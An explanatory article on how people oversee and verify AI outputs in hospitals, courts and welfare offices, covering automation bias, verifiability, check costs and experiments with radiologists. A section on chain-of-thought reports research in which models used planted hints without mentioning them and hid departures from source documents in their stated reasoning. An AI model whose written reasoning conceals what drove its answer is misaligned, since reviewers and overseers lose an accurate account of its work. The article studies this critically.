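# Checking the Work of AI Systems: Human Oversight and Backup Checks in High-Stakes Fields

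## What it means to oversee an AI by checking its work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, and intervene when needed, to reduce harm. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and software companies rely on it when a person checks an AI's draft or recommendation before anyone acts on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for oversight, adds that it has to be deliberate. An organisation assigns the job to particular people, trains them, and judges the oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

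Verification is narrower than oversight and means finding out whether a particular output is correct. An engineer who shuts down a system because it has stopped responding is overseeing it without verifying anything. A clerk who spots a wrong decision and has no power to change it has verified an output but has not prevented any harm.

The stakes are high when an error can do harm that is severe, hard to reverse, or both. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner causes harm that is both. Wrongly stopping a welfare payment can severely harm the family that lives on it, though the office can pay the money back. A leaked medical record may do little damage at first, but it can't be made secret again. Reversibility affects how soon a check must happen, because review can often wait if the mistake can still be undone later.

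### An invented hospital

A narrow AI is a system built and tested for one defined task, such as spotting bleeding on a brain scan. A general-purpose AI is a system that people can instruct to attempt tasks in many fields. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) examined general-purpose AI.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft 1,000 discharge medication lists a day. Each list tells a patient going home which drugs to take, at what dose, and which old ones to stop. Of these lists, 980 are fine and 20 contain a harmful error, such as a missing blood thinner or the same painkiller listed under two brand names. Nobody knows in advance which 20, so a pharmacist reviews the lists before the patients leave. If the pharmacist signed everything unread, 98% of the lists would still be fine, but 20 people a day, or 7,300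 a year, would go home with instructions that could hurt them.

### Single outputs, running totals and rules

The pharmacist checks individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, in which a person can halt, change or override one output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a specific patient. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the review need not be instant, because outputs held in a batch are still open to correction in the full sense as long as the reviewer can act before they take effect.

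Some faults are invisible at that level. Suppose an update to the model doubles the number of harmful lists from 20 a day to 40. A pharmacist who reads a batch of 50 would on average see one bad list before the update and two after it, but chance alone puts two or more bad lists into about a quarter of batches even when nothing has changed. Over the whole day's 1,000 lists, the increase is clear if somebody finds and counts the errors. Watching results over time in this way is systemic oversight. It leads to different actions, such as retraining the model, redesigning the task, or withdrawing the AI from a group of patients it serves badly, but it comes too late to protect the patients whose lists revealed the pattern.

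Compliance oversight means checking whether the hospital and its supplier follow regulations and contracts. A compliance officer might check that the hospital is running the version of the model it approved and that qualified staff did the reviews, and might order retraining if patient reports pointed to a breach. Reviewers can also choose how much to look at. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, distinguishes monitoring every output from monitoring selected samples.

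Baum and Laux argue that a compulsory signature is not enough for oversight at the real-time level. They call a person whose approval the process needs a "gate", and a person who can step in on a process that otherwise runs by itself a "switch". The pharmacist is a gate, since no list goes out without their signature. Baum and Laux assign oversight to the switch, so someone who approves by habit is acting only as a gate. One person can hold both roles, but the roles conflict because whoever must keep the process moving may lack the distance to judge it. Baum and Laux therefore want someone independent at the systemic or compliance level.

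A useful test of oversight is whether the pharmacist who must approve an AI's medication list would have stopped it if it had been wrong. A log of 1,000 signatures isn't enough to tell, because it shows only that the pharmacist signed. Whether a careful pharmacist in this role counts as an overseer is partly a matter of definition.

### Taking over, catching errors, and doing better together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight may aim at, each more demanding than the one before.

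The least demanding form of oversight is handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the hospital, pharmacists write the lists themselves when the model is down, and they need to know enough about the patients at that moment to do it safely. Handover doesn't catch a fluent, complete list with the wrong dose, because nothing has visibly failed.

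In error detection, the overseer has to notice that an output is inadequate and decide whether to override it. Success depends on how detectable the error is, how able the reviewer is, and whether the available correction works. A pharmacist checking a medication list can spot a dose ten times too high from the list alone, but can find a missing drug only by comparing the list with the patient's records.

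The third aim is synergy, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To achieve it, the reviewer must fix bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged. Suppose the pharmacist corrects 15 of the 20 harmful lists but wrongly suspects 15 good ones and introduces a harmful error into each. The hospital still sends out 20 harmful lists a day, even though the pharmacist detected most of the model's errors. For synergy, that number must be lower than both the model's 20 and the number the pharmacists would produce if they wrote all the lists themselves.

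Organisations often assume they will achieve the third aim while planning for the first. Little evidence supports this assumption. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results. Operators have caught machine errors in some studies, but critics point out that nobody has shown how to reliably combine people and AI so that the pair outperforms either alone. A hospital can reasonably settle for error detection, provided it also counts the errors its reviewers introduce.

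### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the same purpose, reducing risk, and name four conditions that the person in charge must meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes real failures to meet each condition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

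Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The hospital would have a pseudo-option if the pharmacist could correct a list on screen but the ward kept printing the earlier draft.

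A person with the power to intervene also has to know when to use it. This requires epistemic access, which means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes suggested chemotherapy that did not suit the patient. According to the EDPS, its providers counted on oncologists to catch such errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. A lack of time alone can prevent a proper check. One pharmacist who had to clear all 1,000 lists in an eight-hour shift would have under 29 seconds for each, barely enough to open the patient's record.

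Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the overseer's ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take that ability away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators faulted the driver's distraction and a system design that did too little to keep the driver engaged.

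The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the people it affects. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against welfare claims and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number issued over their accuracy. Staff could fail this condition without malice because their employer had given them a goal that competed with checking.

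The conditions usually fail together. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and outputs that were hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. With all these problems, a better override button would have changed little.

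According to Sterz and colleagues, meeting the first three conditions makes someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist who lacks the time or the records to find an error is not morally responsible for missing it, even after signing the list.

The four conditions are useful as a design checklist, but they do not provide a measurement, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in a given setting. A pharmacist might meet all four to a reasonable degree and still miss half the harmful lists. A hospital also needs the standard used by Gaube and colleagues, who judge effectiveness by the harm that oversight prevents.

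### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Even a well-placed and well-meaning reviewer tends to agree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it, and experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when the system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to attend to other work. The pharmacist sees 49 good lists for every bad one, so skimming does no harm nearly every time, and months of this can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

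The underlying problem is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described it in chemical plants, power stations and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers, Bainbridge wrote, regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes some of the hardest. Broadly, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

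Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than average just when lack of practice has left them with less. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that people who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who steps in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

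People also struggle to monitor automatic systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and they can sign off on work in the same way. The company also installed the automatic system because it did the job better than the operator, yet now asks the operator to confirm that the system is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

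The hospital pharmacist's role changes in the same way as that of Bainbridge's operator, although the operator had to keep up with a process in real time, whereas a medication list doesn't change while the pharmacist looks up a kidney test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this change for office work in general, where generative AI moves people from producing content to evaluating it. A pharmacist who receives a finished draft has to seek out separately what they would have learned about the patient while writing the list, and has to do so with a plausible answer already in view.

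Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. Suppose the hospital's supplier improves the model until only 2 lists in 1,000 are harmful. The pharmacist now reads 499 good lists for every bad one and gets a tenth as much practice at recognising bad ones. Patients may well still be safer. Even if the pharmacist caught neither of the two, no more harmful lists would go out than when the pharmacist caught 18 of 20. But patients' safety would then depend on the model alone, and if a later update brought the old error rate back, the pharmacist would be out of practice at finding errors.

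## Deciding whether a person can check the output

Even a skilled pharmacist with plenty of time can find an error in an AI-generated medication list only if they have access to information that would reveal it. Some outputs can't be checked this way, no matter who reviews them. Adding an explanation to each list doesn't necessarily solve this. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. An account of which factors influenced the model's output usually doesn't let them do that, even when the account is accurate.

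Fok and Weld set a strict standard for "helps", which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

### A path through a maze

Suppose an AI is asked whether any path leads through a maze from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. A person given only that answer can either trust it or solve the maze themselves, and solving the maze makes the AI pointless. If the AI also draws a path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. They can accept every answer whose path crosses no walls and spend their effort on the other mazes.

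A pair that works this way can beat both of its members even if the AI is poor. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels images correctly 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers are easy to verify. The person accepts the correct 10% and labels the other 90% unaided, so together they score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, or 82%. (This assumes that the images the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the rest.)

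The drawn path is a certificate, which is something supplied with an answer to make the answer quick to check. Fok and Weld borrow the idea from computer science, where NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, however long it takes to find one. Their example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible colourings, and with every known method the search can grow exponentially with the number of points. But checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. A proof that a computer can check line by line is also a certificate. The maze is a looser fit because a computer can solve it quickly, but a person still takes much longer to find a path than to check one.

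Certificates like these can only prove that a solution exists. A valid path shows that there is a way out. If the path runs through a wall, another might still exist, and the person has to look for it. If the AI answers that there is no way out, it has no path to draw.

The same thing happens with a medication list. If the model links each drug to a current prescription, the pharmacist can quickly confirm that every drug on the list belongs there. But the links can't show whether any drugs are missing, and a missing blood thinner is one of the errors the pharmacist most needs to find.

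A small change in the question can also mean that a certificate no longer proves the answer. If a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, a path to that exit proves that it can be reached but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, though the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. They treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and a path covering 90% of the route might still save enough work to be useful.

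### What experiments with explanations have found

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with the help of AI explanations. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both even though the explanation did not allow verification. But it also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

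The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. All five successes came from mazes and question answering, while many of the failures came from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, where no explanation could settle the answer. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a good explanation from that of a checkable task. They are consistent with a meta-analysis cited in *ComplLLM* (2026), which found that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

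Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can help a person check the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can quickly verify the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the AI but could miss that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and so accept a wrong answer. A bad explanation can also lead a person to reject a correct answer. Occasionally, an explanation does reveal that the AI's reasoning is wrong, for example if it diagnoses lung cancer from a spot outside the lung.

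In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's suggestions affects over-reliance, which they measured as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They suspected that people accept wrong answers partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In five studies, 731 people recruited online looked for the true exit among four in a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests.

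In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. The researchers had expected a benefit in the 25 × 25 mazes too. They think a path saves little effort when the maze is easy enough to solve by eye.

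In the second study, some people got the path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who got no path. The written directions held the same information as the highlighting, but following them took too much work.

In another version, the highlighted path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. This result comes from only 45 decisions, as 15 people each saw three wrong suggestions. Software that can colour an illegal move has also already detected the error, so it could reject the answer without a person checking it.

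In the fourth study, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These were low-stakes puzzles, and the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible fault. A hospital model can write a wrong dose with a tidy justification that shows no such fault. The size of the effects may not carry over to pharmacists, but the direction probably will. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to engage with explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

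### Five questions to ask about an output

Verifiability has a precedent in research on human groups. Fok and Weld cite the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who asked when one member of a group can demonstrate a correct answer to the others. For that to happen, the group needs a shared system for judging answers, enough information, and members who know enough to recognise a solution. The first three questions below adapt those conditions to a reviewer, and the other two come from the maze.

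1. Is there a settled standard of correctness? Two competent pharmacists should agree on whether a dose exceeds the limit for a patient with weak kidneys. They may reasonably disagree on whether a frail patient would be better off without a cholesterol drug, and then the reviewer can offer a second opinion but can't verify the first.

2. Can the reviewer reach the evidence? It has to come from outside the output. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents challenged them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had invented too, according to Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such incidents. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a check that worked. Lawyers in *Arbuckle v Tanner* obtained an independent transcript of a hearing, compared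 it with the AI-generated one their opponents had filed, and found 39 discrepancies.

3. Does the reviewer have the skill? Anyone can see a line cross a wall, but it takes a radiologist to see a small bleed on a brain scan. A pharmacist who can check the dose of a chemotherapy drug may be unable to judge whether it was the right drug for the tumour.

4. Is checking cheaper than redoing the work? Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting and costs an experienced colleague 15 minutes of checking. That may still be a sensible trade if the result is better, but it saves no labour.

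5. Would an omission show? As with a drug missing from a medication list, the reviewer can find a gap only by starting from the source.

The reviewer needs a standard, evidence and skill to verify the output. If checking takes as much effort as doing the work, the organisation can give the work back to people or ask the supplier for a certificate. If omissions wouldn't be visible in the output, someone has to look for them separately. The table applies the questions to five outputs a hospital might get from an AI.

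| Output | Settled standard? | Evidence within reach? | Does the reviewer have the skill? | Cheaper than redoing? | Would an omission show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation of a drug study | Yes, for whether it exists and what it reports | Yes, if the reviewer can open the study | Almost anyone can confirm that it exists; judging its relevance takes training | Yes | No, a contrary study would stay out of sight |
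| Dose calculated from body weight | Yes | Yes, the patient's weight and the dosing rule | A pharmacist does | Hardly, because redoing a short sum is the check | Usually, if the rule names every input |
| Brain scan read for bleeding | Mostly, though experts disagree on faint cases | Yes, the scan | A radiologist does | For confirming a marked bleed, yes; for ruling out others, no | Only if the radiologist searches the whole scan |
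| Ten-page summary of a 300-page record | For the facts, yes; for what matters most, only partly | Yes, the full record | A clinician does | For single statements with page references, yes; for completeness, no | No |
| Forecast that a patient will return within 30 days | Not when the decision is due | No, the outcome lies in the future | Nobody can verify it in advance | No | A missing risk factor might show |

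The long summary looks easier to check than it is, because each statement in it may be easy to check on its own. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) explains that to check a scientific paper, a reader has to pick out the claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Prose makes this laborious because it leaves many of the links between claims, evidence, and assumptions implicit, so every reader has to rebuild them.

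Longer outputs take more effort to check. In the simple model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), checking takes at least *c* × *E*, where *E* is the number of decisions in the output and *c* is the effort spent per decision. More trust in the AI lowers *c*, but a summary twice as long still takes twice as long to check unless a machine can test whether it is correct. Liang assumes this proportionality rather than proving it, though it fits the summary well. Page references would lower the effort per statement, but they wouldn't help a doctor discover that the summary left out an allergy on page 212. To find that omission, the doctor would need to read or search the record that the summary was meant to replace.

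A person can't judge an AI's forecast by a single outcome. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, both of whom an AI rates as unlikely to default. One repays and the other doesn't, yet the lender had equal reason to follow the advice both times. They conclude that people should judge their reliance on an AI by whether it could be expected to do better than they would, rather than by how a single case turned out. When a model forecasts whether a patient will return to the hospital, a reviewer can still confirm that it used the right age and medical history. But the reviewer needs results from many patients to tell whether the forecasts are good. Among patients given a 20% chance of returning, about 20% should return.

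### When a check is worth its cost

Even a possible check may not be worth making. It pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *V* + *F*

where *p* is the probability that an output is wrong and *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check catches. *L* is the avoided loss, the average harm that catching an error prevents. *V* is the verification cost, meaning the time, skill and evidence a person needs to verify one output, here expressed in money. *F* is the expected cost of false alarms, in which the check rejects or changes a correct output.

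At the invented hospital, 20 in 1,000 medication lists are harmful, so *p* is 0.02. Suppose the pharmacist catches 15 of those 20, so *d* is 0.75, and each catch prevents an average of $2,000 of harm. The expected benefit is then 0.02 × 0.75 × $2,000 = $30 per list. Checking a list takes a pharmacist six minutes, which costs $6 at $60 an hour. If the pharmacist also queries 2% of the good lists by mistake, and each query costs $25 in phone calls and delay, false alarms add 0.98 × 0.02 × $25 = $0.49. The check is worth doing because it costs $6.49 per list and prevents an expected $30 of harm. It also takes 100 hours of pharmacists' time a day, or between 12 and 13 people on eight-hour shifts.

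The result depends heavily on the false alarms. If the pharmacist also introduced a harmful error into 15 good lists, as in the earlier example, those errors would cost $2,000 each, or an average of $30 per list. That would cancel the whole benefit, even before counting the pharmacist's pay.

Whether the check is worth its cost also depends on the error rate. With the other numbers unchanged, the check costs more than it saves when fewer than about 4 lists in 1,000 are harmful. If the supplier reduced the rate to 2 in 1,000, the check would save $3 per list but cost $6.50. The hospital might still check lists that contain a blood thinner, because an error in those does far more than $2,000 of harm.

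The test compares a check only with no check at all, so a poor check can pass. Suppose the pharmacist has 29 seconds per list and the detection rate drops to 10%. The benefit is $4 per list and the cost is about $0.97, so the rushed check passes even though 18 of the 20 harmful lists go out. The hospital should therefore compare the net gains, which are $23.51 per list for the six-minute check and about $3 for the rushed one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses a related formula, which subtracts the cost of teamwork from the accuracy it adds. Each institution has to choose how heavily to weigh that cost.

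Disputes over the test are likely to be about *L*. The hospital pays for the pharmacist, but the patient suffers most of the harm, so a hospital that counts only its own expenses will check too little. The two sides of the formula are also linked. If people skip checks that take effort, as they did in the maze studies, a certificate that makes checking easier will probably also raise the detection rate.

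### Why a model's stated reasoning may mislead

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer, but nothing in the way a model produces text guarantees this. The steps can form a convincing argument that played no part in producing the answer, so a reviewer may be wrong to treat them as a record of the model's process.

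One way to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to plant a hint in the question, then check whether the answer follows the hint and the reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often used such a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites work in which models kept writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test that can detect when a model answers "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?".

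Another test is to remove a step from a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 models and found that in most of them, removing a step usually made no difference. By contrast, 74% to 88% of the steps from OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on the sixth, a set of medical questions. A model that has learned a fact can answer without the argument for it, so a step that makes no difference need not be dishonest. But a doctor can learn little from such a step about why the model answered as it did.

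A model's reasoning can also hide departures from the source when a person is checking a summary. In tests on documents, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that when GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Fok and Weld think that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. People often guess an answer and justify it afterwards, which doesn't make a sound justification any worse. If the model writes that it halved a dose because a kidney test came back at 28, the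 pharmacist can look up the test result and the dosing rule. If both are right, the reason supports the dose, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness becomes important when someone wants to predict how the model will handle future patients.

It is less clear whether step-by-step reasoning helps experts in practice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

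| Format | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% (first choice) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

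Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer, so the reasoning gave them little extra protection. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors, which may well be true compared with the ranked list. Part of the advantage of radiologists who saw the reasoning may reflect that GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps.

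The researchers tried to separate the two effects by keeping only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 89.6% with the bare answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this restriction excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so none of the formats achieved synergy. The study is a good reason to be wary of ranked lists from a model that is often wrong, but it is weak evidence that written reasoning lets an expert verify a diagnosis.

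### Invented legal citations

A reference to a court case is one of the easiest outputs to check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that takes a citation and finds the case, if it exists. Other mistakes take more work to find. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the lawyer's point. A commercial database can show whether a later court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice that the AI has left out a strong argument.

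Yet invented cases keep reaching judges. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who compiles the database of such incidents, had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The figure in mid-May was 1,455. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin generally counts an incident only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database omits inventions that nobody noticed.

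New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and credits better models and tools for most of the decline. The latest figures may still rise as older decisions come to light. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings involved AI.

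Even an easy check offers no protection unless it is done on the version that is sent out. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review a lower court's order. The petition cited a nonexistent decision by that same appeal court, along with real cases that did not support the argument. On 30 June the court dismissed the petition and ordered the lawyer to explain. The lawyer replied that AI software normally did the research and wrote a first draft, and that the lawyer then verified every citation. The lawyer claimed to have done the same this time, but said that the final edits had gone into the wrong version and the court had received the AI's original draft.

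Florida requires people who file court documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). On 12 August the judges ruled that a mix-up of drafts did not excuse a lawyer's failure to verify, and referred the lawyer to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. Hopkins concludes from this that an approval should apply to one specific version, so that any later change is visible.

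The lawyer had also sent the court the corrected petition, without the invented cases. It still left out the decisions that went against the client, even though Florida courts had held since at least 1979 that they could not review this kind of order. Looking up every citation in the corrected petition would not have revealed the omission.

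## Arranging the review so that people use their own judgement

Even when reviewers can check an output, how an organisation sets up the review affects whether they do. A hospital decides who looks at the case first, what the reviewer sees, how long they have, and what they must do to accept or reject a draft. A poor arrangement can lead reviewers to approve wrong drafts or spoil correct ones.

### How far a wrong suggestion can mislead an expert

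In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers had simulated the AI and made 12 of its suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

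A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. The last two columns of the table show how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable, with 30 readings in each group.

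| Reader's experience | Mammograms: accuracy with a right suggestion | Mammograms: accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans: rated unremarkable with a false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

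Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced readers of brain scans were not swayed by false alarms, but the most experienced readers of mammograms still misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. One reason may be that a false alarm on a brain scan points to a particular spot, which an expert can inspect and dismiss.

When an AI misses something, the reader has no such spot to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images less closely. A pharmacist may likewise skip part of a patient's record because the draft list seems to cover it.

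About a quarter of the AI's suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, far more than a hospital should tolerate, and in large screening trials AI support has raised cancer detection. But the experiment shows what happens when the AI is wrong, and the hospital employs a reviewer for those cases.

### Who sees the case first

One proposed remedy, cognitive forcing, requires reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. It is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A pharmacist who starts from the patient's record has to look for evidence and form a view, which they can then reconsider in light of the AI's draft. This also gives the pharmacist regular practice in making judgements and leaves a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

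In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether making a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion helps people when the AI starts to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's suggestion before they listened. The other half listened first, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, and could change the answer after seeing the suggestion. Everyone heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the suggestions to be right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests.

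Accuracy across the two groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have scored 50%. Cognitive forcing, which required people to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, had no overall benefit. In the last block, people who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

People's final answers became significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but the answers they recorded before seeing the AI did not, so some participants must have recorded the right answer and then given it up. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers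 asked about changes.

More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, although adjusting for experience did not change the result. The AI's accuracy also fell abruptly, from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, always in the same order, whereas a fault in a real hospital might be subtler or come and go. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much of that block's result came from the bad advice alone. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on cognitive forcing by itself, but it does not show that the technique never works. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it could reduce over-reliance.

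*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two orders with an AI that was usually right. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on the differences.

Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases. They averaged 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which affect patients most directly, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored a significant 8.9 points higher.

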